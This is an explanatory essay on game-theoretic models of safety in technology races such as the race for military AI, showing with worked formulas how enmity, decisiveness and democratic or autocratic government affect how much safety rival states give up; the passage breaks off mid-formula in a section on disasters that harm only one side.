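# Democracies, autocracies and safety in technology races

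## Why a technology race puts pressure on safety

A technology race is a contest between states or firms to be first with an invention that would give the winner a large advantage. The race for the atomic bomb is the best-known case, and many people now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. If the invention could also cause a disaster, each racer has to decide how much effort to divert from speed to safety. Political scientists and economists study that decision with small mathematical models. In most of these models, the racers differ only in how good they are at research. Real rivals often differ in how they are governed too. One may be a democracy, whose ruler can lose office at the next election, and the other an autocracy, whose ruler answers to a party, an army or a family. That difference may change how much safety each side is willing to give up,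 and therefore how much danger everyone else faces.

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (US Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth weighed the risks of moving slowly against the risks of carelessness and judged the first to be larger. He called military AI a race, concluded that "speed wins", and told his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means whether an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also named testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must clear away "blockers", and in remarks that appear in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* he promised to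 take "a wartime approach" to people and policies that stood in the way. That could mean faster testing as easily as less testing, and a statement of intent does not show how many accidents will follow.

### The base model

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models that comparison as a game between two states, each of which knows that the other is making the same comparison.

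Each state starts with a *capability*, x, which is its research strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues have in mind things like national income and military spending. They hold x fixed because, they argue, this kind of race usually ends before a state can greatly increase its military budget.

The one thing a state chooses is its *safety level*, s, a number between 0 and 1. It is the probability that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins the race and puts the technology to use. Safety costs speed at a rate of one for one, so a state's *performance*, k, is what remains of its capability after it has paid for safety:

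k = x − s

A state with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.8 performs at 0.7. If it lowers its safety level to 0.7, its performance rises to 0.8.

Better performance improves the odds of winning without settling the matter. The chance that state i beats state j is

P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Economists call a rule of this sort a contest success function. They use such rules for races between firms because research involves luck, and the weaker laboratory sometimes gets there first. Only the gap between the two performances counts: add the same amount to both and the odds stay where they were.

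The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, which determines how much a given lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the state in front wins 50% of the time if m = 0, about 52% if m = 1, 73% if m = 10, and more than 99% if m = 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when the new technology builds on a known approach, so that money and skill produce progress predictably, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. They concede that m is hard to measure. As a proxy, they use how certain the scientists and officials of the day sounded about progress, which is a rough guide at best because people in a race can be confident about progress and turn out to be wrong.

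Emery-Xu and colleagues measure the pay-off of every outcome on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 to a competitor and a disaster is worth 0.

| Outcome | Probability | Worth to state i | Worth to state j |
|---|---|---|---|
| i wins and the technology works | P(i wins) × s_i | 1 | 1 − η |
| j wins and the technology works | P(j wins) × s_j | 1 − η | 1 |
| Disaster, whoever wins | the remainder | 0 | 0 |

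The Greek letter η (eta) stands for *enmity*: how much worse a safe victory by the rival is than one's own. Multiply each outcome by its probability, add up, and state i expects

s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins).

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which applies the same pay-offs to competing firms, interprets enmity as how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster, and at an enmity of 1 a state considers the two equally bad.

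Enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals, as the word suggests, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would hurt no matter who won. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a next-generation fighter jet. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to sacrifice much safety to build one first, because coming second would do them little harm. The same two states could have low enmity over the jet and high enmity over an invention that upsets the balance of power between them.

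Parts of this model are much simpler than any real race. It assumes that only the winner uses the technology, so only the winner's carelessness can do harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests carry risk too, they found that states invested less in safety overall, because part of the benefit of one state's care then goes to its rival. The model also assumes that disaster is equally bad for both sides. Bova and colleagues suggest that this could hold even for a disaster short of the end of the world, such as an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology. But the equal zeros in the bottom row of the table are a strong assumption, and politics can matter here, since a state that fears disaster more than its rival does would give it a lower value.

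In the model, safety is only a disadvantage until the race is over, when its benefit arrives in the form of a technology that works. But careful engineering can sometimes save time during the race, because a programme that has an accident halfway through has to stop and find out why. Where it does, the pressure on safety is weaker than the formula implies, at least for the first and easiest precautions.

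### Two equal rivals

Suppose that the two states have the same capability and know it, that decisiveness m is 10, and that enmity η is 0.5. The values of m and η keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates for any actual race.

If both states choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time. A state's own victory is worth 0.8 on average, because one victory in five ends in disaster. The rival's victory is worth half of that, 0.4, so each state's expected payoff is 0.6.

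Now let one of them cut its safety level to 0.7 while the other stays put. The lead of 0.1 in performance lifts its chance of winning to 73%. A victory is worth less to it than before, 0.7 in place of 0.8, but it wins far more often:

0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.4 = 0.62

The side that cuts safety gains a little, but most of the harm falls on others. The rival's expected value drops from 0.60 to 0.47, and the chance of a disaster rises from 20% to 27%.

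The rival can make the same calculation, so it cuts safety too. With both states at 0.7, the odds are even again and each expects 0.525. Both have given up some safety, and neither has gained an advantage. Yet either state would still benefit from cutting further if the other did not, and this remains true for some distance below 0.7.

| Safety level of both states | Each expects | A state that alone cuts by a further 0.02 expects |
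|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.609 |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.531 |
| 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.454 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.376 |
| 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.299 |

The states stop cutting safety at 0.4. Each now expects 0.30, half of what it expected at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins. Raising safety alone would not help either, because a state that returned to 0.5 would win only 27% of the time and expect 0.28. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. If both states had chosen full safety, each would have expected 0.75. Both know this, but in the model they have no way to commit to it.

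Why 0.4? When two equal states share a safety level s, a small cut of size c raises the chance of winning by m × c / 4. Winning in place of losing is worth the difference between s and (1 − η) × s, which is η × s. That is the gain. The loss comes from the half of all cases in which the state would have won anyway, since its victory is now less safe by c, and so it amounts to c / 2. Gain and loss balance when

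s = 2 / (m × η)

with full safety, s = 1, as the ceiling. For m = 10 and η = 0.5 the formula gives 0.4.

Two equally weak states cut safety as much as two equally strong ones, because the safety level depends only on the product of enmity and decisiveness. If enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.2, or stays at 0.5 while decisiveness falls to 4, both states choose full safety. A race therefore reduces safety only when a rival's victory would hurt and a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

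In these terms, Hegseth's "speed wins" is a claim that m is high, and his talk of adversaries implies that η is high too. If he is right about both, cutting safety is rational, but the United States will gain nothing from it if its rivals reason as he does. If he is wrong about m, the United States gives up safety for very little. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn of this second case, writing that hype about rapid and certain progress can raise risk needlessly.

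The level of 0.4 deserves little weight. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the disasters at stake in technology races, though potentially enormous, may be quite improbable, and nobody has measured m or η for a real race. The directions of the effects are more robust. More enmity lowers safety or leaves it unchanged in every version of the model they solved. More decisiveness lowers safety over most of the range they examined, although risk falls slightly in their simulations at very high values of m when both sides know each other's capabilities.

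### The older model behind it

The game generalises one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016. In the older game, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, as above, but the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This is the special case in which m grows without limit, and two equal rivals would end up with no safety.

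In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, enmity between teams makes such a race more dangerous, and having more teams usually does too. They limit enmity to values between 0 and 1, but note that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which would put enmity above 1. The race is safer when differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by skimping on precautions, because skimping then does little to improve a team's chance of winning.

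They found, surprisingly, that knowing more about capabilities can make disaster more likely. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are drawn at random from between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is one half. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to two thirds. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Teams gain the most from cutting safety when they discover that their capabilities are close, which they can do only if they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered the same three cases (nobody knows, each team knows only its own capability, everybody knows) and found that the effect of knowledge depends on how decisive the race is. In the worked example above, everybody knows.

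Armstrong and colleagues also noted that a race can reach its equilibrium gradually, as each team cuts its precautions a little, sees the others do the same, and cuts again. They thought enmity between teams was the easiest factor to change, by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rival projects, and that better coordination might even allow agreements to keep precautions above the equilibrium level.

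Assuming that the better performer always wins simplifies the mathematics, but it exaggerates the incentive to cut safety, because no real research programme can be sure that a tiny lead will win the race. The version of the model that includes luck is therefore better for studying rivalries between states.

### Regime type

The players in both games differ only in capability, so a democracy and an autocracy with equal capability would make the same choices.

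In political science, *regime type* means how rulers gain and keep power, and above all whether they answer to a broad electorate, as in a democracy, or to a narrow group, as in an autocracy. Researchers measure it mostly by asking experts. The largest effort is V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), based at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country specialists. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. A country scores well if it has free and fair elections with universal suffrage, parties and a press that can operate freely, and courts and a legislature that can check the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025.

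Each of those totals covers two different groups. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* gives V-Dem's breakdown: 31 liberal democracies, 56 electoral democracies (which hold proper elections but have weaker checks on the government), 57 electoral autocracies (which hold elections that fall short of that standard), and 35 closed autocracies. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries from 0 to 100, the Economist Intelligence Unit from 0 to 10, and the Polity Project from −10 to +10.

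Democracy scales do not always agree, and they now differ on the United States. V-Dem cut the country's score from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year and moved it from liberal to electoral democracy. Freedom House lowered its score by three points to 81 but still rates it as free. The Economist Intelligence Unit gives it 7.65 and calls it a "flawed democracy". The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs the Polity Project, had already stopped calling it a democracy. Some academics dispute such ratings altogether. China's position is less in doubt, as Nord and colleagues place it among the lowest scorers in the world.

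Autocracies also differ in ways that a single score does not capture. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a data set of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime as the leading group and its rules, which can outlast any one ruler. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same group and the regime continued. The classes listed by the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg include rule by a party, the military, a monarch or an oligarchy, and mixtures such as military rule that is also personal. A general who must keep fellow officers content and a hereditary king are both autocrats, but there is no obvious reason they would fear a laboratory accident equally.

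"Democracy" and "autocracy" are therefore best seen as two ends of a scale, with several kinds of autocracy near one end. A model of a race has to reduce these differences to one or two numbers. How can regime type enter a game whose players differ only in capability? Once it does, how much safety does each state choose, and does the more cautious state lose because of its caution? Do the rivalries of the last century, or the present one between the United States and China, resemble what the model predicts?

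## How a model represents different political systems

Emery-Xu and colleagues represent regime type in their game by changing the value each state places on a disaster. In the base model, a disaster is worth 0 to both states. A short extension replaces that 0 with a separate *disaster value*, d, for each state, which is lower for democracies than for autocracies. Winning safely is still worth 1, and a safe victory by the rival is still worth 1 − η.

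The disaster value d is the share of the race's value that a state keeps after a disaster, so the loss is 1 − d. To a state with a disaster value of 0.25, a disaster is worth a quarter as much as a safe victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that a disaster reduces the value of the race "by a factor of" d, which could be misread to mean that d is the size of the loss. On that reading, democracies, which have low disaster values, would lose least from a disaster and have the least reason to prevent one, which is the opposite of their argument. They also treat a higher average disaster value as meaning more autocracies and more risk, which fits d as the share that remains.

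Emery-Xu and colleagues justify giving democracies the lower values by analogy with war, where they say democracies take more care than autocracies to limit casualties. Testing whether that is true, and whether it carries over to laboratories, would require evidence from outside the game. Nothing in the game's mathematics refers to elections, parties or courts. It simply assumes that democracies are more cautious, and one consequence is that races become more dangerous as autocracies make up a larger share of the racers.

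Disaster values can also differ for non-political reasons. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory does less damage in a country with good hospitals, and a contaminated test site does less harm where there is plenty of empty land. The base model excludes such differences by assuming that a disaster harms every state equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a weapon that sets fire to the atmosphere. In the extension, states can weigh the same damage differently, and regime type is meant to explain this difference in attitude. Measuring d for real states would require separating the attitude from the damage.

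Each state draws its disaster value at random from the same distribution, independently of its capability. This assumption is convenient but doubtful, because capability comes partly from national income and rich countries are more often democracies. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge the correlation in a note but say it may not hold among states in a technology race. They may well be right, since a poor autocracy cannot enter such a race, and the autocracies that do enter are likely to be rich or at least powerful.

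The two states' draws are also independent of each other, which is harder to defend. This makes a democracy just as likely as an autocracy to race against a democracy. But two democracies rarely go to war with each other, and if they also seldom become serious rivals, races involving at least one autocracy are more common than independent draws would produce.

### Effective enmity

With its own disaster value, state i expects

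s_i × P(i wins) + (1 − η) × s_j × P(j wins) + d_i × P(disaster).

The first two terms come from the base model. The third adds very little complication, even though the chance of a disaster depends on both safety levels and on who wins.

Subtracting the same amount from the value of every outcome, or dividing every value by the same positive number, does not change which choice is best, just as the hottest day of the year is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. We can therefore subtract d from all three values, which brings disaster back to 0, and then divide the results by 1 − d, which brings a safe victory back to 1.

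| Outcome | Worth to the state | After subtracting d | After dividing by 1 − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wins and the technology works | 1 | 1 − d | 1 |
| Its rival wins and the technology works | 1 − η | 1 − η − d | 1 − η / (1 − d) |
| Disaster | d | 0 | 0 |

The last column has the same form as the base model, with one difference: η / (1 − d) now stands where η used to be. This is the state's *effective enmity*. A state with any disaster value below 1 behaves exactly as if a disaster were worth 0 to it and its enmity were

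η / (1 − d).

Emery-Xu and colleagues do not print this derivation in the article, but it follows directly from the pay-offs that they do print.

If enmity is 0.5 and a disaster is worth 0.25, the state values winning safely at 1, a rival's victory at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from each gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and dividing by 0.75 gives 1, 0.33 and 0. The effective enmity is 0.5 / 0.75, or 0.67. Compared with winning safely, a rival's victory is a loss of 0.5 and a disaster is a loss of 0.75, so the rival's victory is two thirds as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues defined enmity this way in the simpler model. The state is no more hostile to its rival than before, since coming second is still a loss of 0.5, but it has less to fear from the gamble that might prevent that outcome.

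In the worked example of two equal rivals, with decisiveness at 10 and enmity at 0.5, both states stopped cutting safety at 0.4. If one of them has a disaster value of 0.25, a further cut of 0.02 raises its expected value from 0.450 to 0.452, so it keeps cutting. If both have a disaster value of 0.25, they stop at 0.3. The formula s = 2 / (m × η), which applies only to rivals who are alike, gives the same result when effective enmity replaces enmity.

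There is an upper limit to d if the game is to keep its original shape. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume in the base model that no state prefers a disaster to a safe victory by its rival. With separate disaster values, this requires

d ≤ 1 − η,

which is the same as saying that effective enmity cannot exceed 1. When enmity is 0.5, the limit is a disaster value of 0.5. A state above the limit would rather see the technology go wrong than see its rival succeed with it, and it would be glad if the rival's precautions failed. For a disaster that kills people on both sides that would be an extreme attitude, though rulers who expect to be destroyed if they lose might hold it.

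The disaster value can also be negative, since zero is only the value the base model assigns to a disaster. A state that fears disaster more than the base model assumes has a value below zero. With an enmity of 0.5 and a disaster value of −0.5, for instance, effective enmity falls to 0.33.

In several of their simulations, Emery-Xu and colleagues set enmity at 0.9, which makes the upper limit on the disaster value 0.1. Two states with disaster values between 0 and that limit then have effective enmities between 0.9 and 1, and will behave almost identically. At an enmity of 0.2, effective enmity can range from 0.2 to 1. Differences in how much states mind a disaster can therefore matter most when coming second is unwelcome but bearable. When enmity is very high, a democracy would need a disaster value well below zero to act very differently from an autocracy.

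Effective enmity also makes the theory harder to test. A state with an enmity of 0.67 and a disaster value of 0 makes exactly the same choices as one with an enmity of 0.5 and a disaster value of 0.25. If historians find that a government skimped on precautions, they cannot tell from that alone whether it cared little about accidents or greatly feared losing. This matters for comparing regime types because the extension lets disaster values differ between the two states but keeps enmity the same for both. A democracy might fear both disaster and defeat more than its rival does, and the effects on its precautions could cancel out. To show that democracies fear disaster more, researchers need evidence from outside the race, or records of what their rulers feared at the time.

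### Risk tolerance is the same thing

People often describe the difference between governments in terms of attitudes to risk, calling democracies cautious and autocrats gamblers. In this game, that is equivalent to describing the difference in terms of how bad a disaster would be.

Economists describe an attitude to risk with a *utility function*, u, which turns the material worth of an outcome into how much the person choosing cares about it. Suppose that, in some material measure such as national income, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe victory by the rival 0.5 and a disaster 0. If a cautious ruler's utility is the square root of these amounts and a gambler's is their square, the cautious ruler values the three outcomes at 1, 0.71 and 0, and the gambler values them at 1, 0.25 and 0. A safe victory by the rival is therefore closer in value to winning for the cautious ruler, but closer to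 a disaster for the gambler.

Only one feature of these numbers affects what either ruler does:

[u(win) − u(rival wins)] / [u(win) − u(disaster)].

The reason is the same as in the table above. With three outcomes, subtraction and division can always set the best to 1 and the worst to 0, so only the position of the middle one describes the ruler's preferences. The gap between the best and middle outcomes, divided by the gap between the best and worst, is 0.29 for the cautious ruler, 0.75 for the gambler and 0.5 for a ruler who takes the material amounts at face value. In the race, winning is worth 1, a rival's victory 1 − η and a disaster d, so this ratio is η / (1 − d), which is effective enmity again.

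Effective enmity can also be read as the highest chance of disaster a ruler would accept in a gamble to avoid losing. The ruler chooses between a certain, safe victory by the rival and a gamble that ends either in the ruler's own safe victory or in a disaster. The cautious ruler would take the gamble if the chance of disaster were at most 29%, and the gambler if it were at most 75%. With decisiveness at 10, two equally capable states would settle at a safety level of 0.68 if both had cautious rulers and 0.27 if both had gamblers, even though the rulers face the same material outcomes in both cases.

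In the model, disliking risk and disliking disasters lead to the same behaviour in the race, so neither can be singled out as the reason democracies choose more safety. A survey or an experiment might separate the two motives.

A single ratio can describe what a ruler wants only because the model has just three outcomes. With even one more, it no longer can, and real accidents range from a ruined laboratory to mass death. A government might care little about a series of small accidents but greatly fear a large one, while its rival worries about both. One disaster value per state cannot represent that difference, so it is safest to interpret d as a state's attitude to one particular kind of disaster.

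### Who inside the state bears the disaster

States do not have feelings about disasters, and the people who govern them may be affected very differently from the people they govern. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), built a model of war around this point. They look at each country through the eyes of whoever has the deciding say, who might be a president, a monarch, the middle member of an oligarchy or the median voter. That person has a share a of what the country puts at risk by fighting and receives a share a′ of what it gains by winning. The ratio between the two is *political bias*:

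B = a′ / a.

A ruler with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses as the whole country would. With a bias above 1, the ruler gives too much weight to the gains.

In one example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each side 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. A country that attacks can expect to gain 20, which is half of 40. It can expect to lose 30, made up of 10 for the war itself and 20 for the even chance of defeat. Attacking is therefore a mistake for the country as a whole. But a ruler with a bias of 2 counts the gains double, compares 40 with 30, and attacks. Any ruler with a bias above 1.5 would do the same. The bias depends only on the ratio of the ruler's share of the spoils to their share of the country's wealth, so a king who owns 10% of the country and would keep 20% of the spoils has the same bias as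 a minister with 1% and 2%.

For Jackson and Morelli, these gains include more than money. An autocrat may want glory, and generals may gain power from a war or a way to keep their troops busy. Democratic rulers can have a positive bias too, if a war would help them at the next election or enrich companies run by their friends. A bias can also be below 1, as when a democratic ruler expects to lose office after a defeat and so gives the losses too much weight. Jackson and Morelli think it reasonable to suppose that democracies are less biased on average, because checks and balances constrain their rulers. But they say that the absence of bias, not democracy itself, keeps the peace in their model.

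Their model is about wars, but the ratio carries over to a technology race with little trouble. Suppose a ruler receives a share g of the benefit of beating the rival and bears a share c of the harm from a disaster. On the base model's scale, beating the rival is worth η more to the country than losing to it, and g × η more to the ruler. A disaster instead of a safe victory costs the country 1 and costs the ruler c. Dividing one by the other gives the ruler's effective enmity:

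(g / c) × η, or B × η.

A bias of B multiplies enmity by B, and a disaster value of d divides it by 1 − d, so a bias of B has the same effect as a disaster value of 1 − 1/B. The table lists equivalent values of each, with the safety level that two equally capable and equally biased rivals would choose when enmity is 0.5 and decisiveness is 10.

| Political bias (B) | Equivalent disaster value (d) | Effective enmity | Safety level of both |
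|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The two devices are mathematically interchangeable but mean different things. A state with a high disaster value makes risky choices that reflect what it wants, whereas a biased ruler may make risky choices that the country's own citizens would refuse. Suppose that decisiveness is again 10 and enmity is 0.3 for the people of both countries, but each country has a ruler with a bias of 2. Rulers who weighed the race as their citizens do would settle at a safety level of 0.67. The biased rulers settle at 0.33, which doubles the chance of disaster from one in three to two in three.

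Bias also helps in comparing political systems, because it replaces a vague question about national character with a more concrete one about who gets hurt. An accident at a provincial laboratory may kill hundreds of people nearby. An autocrat in a distant capital, who controls the newspapers and faces no election, bears very little of that harm, so c is small and bias is high. A prime minister may be just as far away but could lose office over the accident. It is harder to say which system's leaders benefit more from winning, since winning can bring prestige as well as power, and presidents enjoy prestige as much as dictators do.

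If a disaster would ignite the atmosphere, an autocrat would bear as large a share of the harm as anyone else, so any remaining bias in the autocrat's decision must come from the gains. Regime type should therefore matter most for disasters that rulers expect to survive, both politically and physically, and least for those that would spare no one. This prediction does not follow if a model sets the disaster value by regime type alone. The ruler's own exposure also limits the analogy with military casualties, because soldiers who die in battle are rarely the people who decided to fight. A ruler who is careless with soldiers' lives is not necessarily careless with a technology that could kill the ruler too.

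Removing bias helps less in a race than in the war model. Jackson and Morelli show that two countries with unbiased rulers never fight if they can pay each other to keep the peace and can be trusted to honour the deal. No such deal is possible in the race, and two unbiased rulers still cut safety to 0.4 under the table's conditions.

Voters may not even want an unbiased ruler, so democratic choice does not guarantee a cautious government. In the war model, a ruler known to be eager to fight can extract payments from a neighbour who is not. In the example above, if one country's ruler has a bias of 3 and the other's is unbiased, the second country pays the first 10 to be left alone. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, published later in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*, extends the model to rulers who stay in power for a long time and finds that a country that can choose its ruler will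 always choose one who is biased towards war.

Jackson and Morelli find that when countries cannot pay each other, citizens prefer a ruler who weighs costs and benefits as they do. The race model has no payments, so a country cannot use a reputation for recklessness to extract anything from its rival. But Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states could make races safer by sharing technology with weaker competitors or compensating them for staying out. If that became normal practice, a country might profit from having a ruler who seemed not to mind a disaster.

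## What each state does when its rival is governed differently

Effective enmity describes what one state wants, but how much safety that state chooses also depends on its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues state formally, in their Proposition 8, that a race becomes safer, or at least no less safe, as the average cost of a disaster to the competing states rises. The cost of a disaster is 1 − d, so a higher average cost means a lower average disaster value and, on their assumption about regime type, more democracies in the race. In the discussion before the proposition, they add that a democracy will choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

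Proposition 8 is about average safety across all the pairs of states that might race. It could be true even if every government ignored its rival, because average safety falls when careless states replace careful ones. The remark about democracies facing autocracies describes a careful state becoming less careful because of who its rival is. If that is right, autocracies make races more dangerous both by cutting their own safety and by giving democracies a reason to cut theirs.

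Emery-Xu and colleagues put the proofs of their propositions in an online appendix. For rivals with the same disaster value, however, Proposition 8 follows from their result on enmity, since raising the disaster value is equivalent to raising enmity, which lowers safety or leaves it unchanged. For two equally capable rivals who know each other's capabilities, the safety level is

s = 2 × (1 − d) / (m × η).

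The safety level is therefore proportional to the loss from a disaster, up to full safety. Below that limit, if the loss falls by a quarter, so does the safety level.

The proposition has to include the words "or at least no less safe" because safety has a ceiling. With an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 3, even two states with a disaster value of 0.25 choose full safety, and replacing them with democracies changes nothing. Regime type matters only in races hostile and decisive enough to make some states choose less than full safety.

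### The best response

The formula for equal rivals does not apply when a democracy races against an autocracy, because the two want different things. Instead, we need each state's *best response*, the safety level that serves it best given its rival's choice.

Suppose that state i raises its safety level by a small amount, c. The extra care helps only if the state wins, so it is worth c × P_i on average, where P_i is the state's chance of winning and P_j its rival's. The extra care also slows the state down, and its chance of winning falls by c × m × P_i × P_j. Whenever it loses a race that it would otherwise have won, it gives up a victory worth s_i and gets a rival's victory worth (1 − ε_i) × s_j. The letter ε (epsilon) stands for effective enmity, η / (1 − d). The state has found its best safety level when the gain equals the loss:

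1 = m × P_j × [s_i − (1 − ε_i) × s_j].

Rearranging gives the best response,

s_i = 1 / (m × P_j) + (1 − ε_i) × s_j,

again with full safety as the ceiling. If the rivals are alike, P_j is one half and s_i equals s_j, which leads back to s = 2 / (m × ε).

An early draft of the article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), contains the same relationship in a less readable form. It gives the conditions that each side's choice must satisfy when capabilities are public, and these rearrange to the formula above, with enmity in place of effective enmity. The draft does not cover regime type, and its own Proposition 8 is a different result.

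A state that chooses more safety makes its rival more likely to win, so P_j depends on s_i and the formula does not give the answer in one step. The equilibrium has to satisfy both states' formulas at once, and it can be found by trial and error with a computer or a calculator.

A rival's carelessness affects the formula partly through P_j. Cutting safety makes the rival faster, so P_j rises and 1 / (m × P_j) falls. This term falls because a state's precautions benefit it only when it wins. As the state's chance of winning shrinks, the benefit of care shrinks in proportion, but the number of victories it would lose by being slower shrinks by less.

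If the rival has cut its safety, its victory is more likely to end in a disaster that harms both states. This also lowers the value of losing, (1 − ε_i) × s_j, so the state will give up more of its own safety to avoid losing.

Both effects point in the same direction. For a small change in the rival's safety level, the state changes its own by

1 − ε_i × P_j

times as much. For a democracy with an effective enmity of 0.5 and even odds, this comes to 0.75. If its rival cuts safety by 0.04, the democracy cuts by 0.03, of which 0.02 is due to the worse odds and 0.01 to the lower value of losing.

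The multiplier lies between 0 and 1 whatever the two states' capabilities. When one state cuts safety, its rival therefore cuts too, but by less, and the successive cuts shrink until they stop. An autocracy cuts safety more than a democracy would in its place, which leads its rival to cut more as well. In the model, a democracy therefore cuts safety more against an autocracy than against another democracy whenever states know each other's capabilities and preferences, except that a democracy under too little pressure may stay at full safety against either kind of rival.

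### Three pairs of equal rivals

In this example, two equally capable states compete, with decisiveness at 10 and enmity at 0.5 as before. A democracy has a disaster value of 0 and an autocracy has one of 0.25, so their effective enmities are 0.5 and 0.67. The disaster values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Pair | Democracy's safety level | Autocracy's safety level | Chance of disaster |
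|---|---|---|---|
| Two democracies | 0.40 each | – | 60% |
| A democracy and an autocracy | 0.35 | 0.34 | 66% |
| Two autocracies | – | 0.30 each | 70% |

The middle row results from replacing one of two democracies, both at 0.40, with an autocracy. The autocracy's best response to a rival at 0.40 is 0.369. The democracy now faces a faster and more dangerous competitor, and its best response is 0.377. The autocracy then goes down to 0.353 and the democracy to 0.365, and so on until the autocracy settles at 0.336 and the democracy at 0.352.

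Most of the added danger comes from these reactions. If the democracy had stayed at 0.40 and the autocracy had stopped at 0.369, the chance of disaster would have risen from 60% to about 62%. It ends up near 66% because each side responds to the other's cuts by cutting further.

An autocracy also responds to how its rival is governed. It chooses a safety level of 0.30 against another autocracy but 0.34 against a democracy, although its attitude to disaster is the same in both races. The democracy is slower, and losing to it is less likely to end in disaster, so the autocracy has less reason to cut corners.

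As a result, the two states behave very much alike when they race each other. Their safety levels differ by less than 0.02, whereas the gap between a pair of democracies and a pair of autocracies is 0.10. A historian who compared the precautions of a democracy and an autocracy in the same race might therefore conclude, wrongly in this example, that regime type was irrelevant. It would be better to compare races that differ only in the regime type of one competitor, but such races are rare in history.

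The autocracy wins the mixed race about 54% of the time because the democracy is more cautious. If the democracy matched the autocracy's safety level, it would win half the time, but its expected value would fall very slightly, from 0.2524 to 0.2518, because the extra wins would not quite make up for the extra accidents.

A democracy has an expected payoff of 0.30 against another democracy and 0.25 against an autocracy. An autocracy, by its own valuation, expects 0.43 against a democracy and 0.40 against another autocracy. Both kinds of state would therefore rather race against a democracy, which is one reason an autocracy might want its rivals to remain cautious even while it cuts its own safety.

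Larger differences in attitude have larger effects. The democracy cuts its safety level to 0.29 against an autocracy with a disaster value of 0.5, which is the upper limit at this level of enmity. The autocracy settles at a safety level of 0.25 and wins 60% of the time. The chance of disaster is 73%, compared with 80% when two such autocracies race.

The results for the three pairs can be combined to apply Proposition 8 to a whole population of states. If autocracies again have a disaster value of 0.25 and states meet at random, the average chance of disaster is 62.7% when a quarter of the states that might race are autocracies, 65.3% when half are, and 67.7% when three quarters are. If two democracies never raced each other, which is possible given how seldom they fight, the average chance in a half-autocratic population would be 67.1%.

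Read literally, though, "average cost" is a little too loose, because a population with varied attitudes faces slightly more risk than a uniform one with the same average disaster value. Suppose every state has a disaster value of 0.125. Any two equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.35, and the chance of disaster is 65%. If instead 49% of states have a disaster value of 0.25 and the rest have 0, the average falls to 0.1225. The average cost of a disaster is therefore higher, and under the proposition the risk should be no greater than before, but the chance of disaster is 65.2%. This happens because the chance of disaster in a mixed pair is slightly higher than the midpoint between the chances for the two kinds of matched pair.

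The discrepancy is tiny, and it disappears if the average rises because democracies replace autocracies or because every state starts to care more about disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their result to the first case. But it would be a mistake to use the proposition to compare two populations when one is more varied than the other.

### Disasters that harm only one side

Much of this depends on the model's assumption that every disaster is *shared*, meaning that it harms both rivals no matter who causes it. A *private* disaster harms only the state that caused it. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention one accident of each kind. Anthrax from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed people in Sverdlovsk but did no physical harm to the United States. The influenza virus of 1977 and 1978, which probably also came from a laboratory, spread beyond the country where it started.

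If disasters are private, the state that comes second no longer needs to worry about the winner's carelessness, and may even welcome it. For a democracy with a disaster value of 0, the best response is

s_i = 1 / (m × P_j) + what losing is worth.

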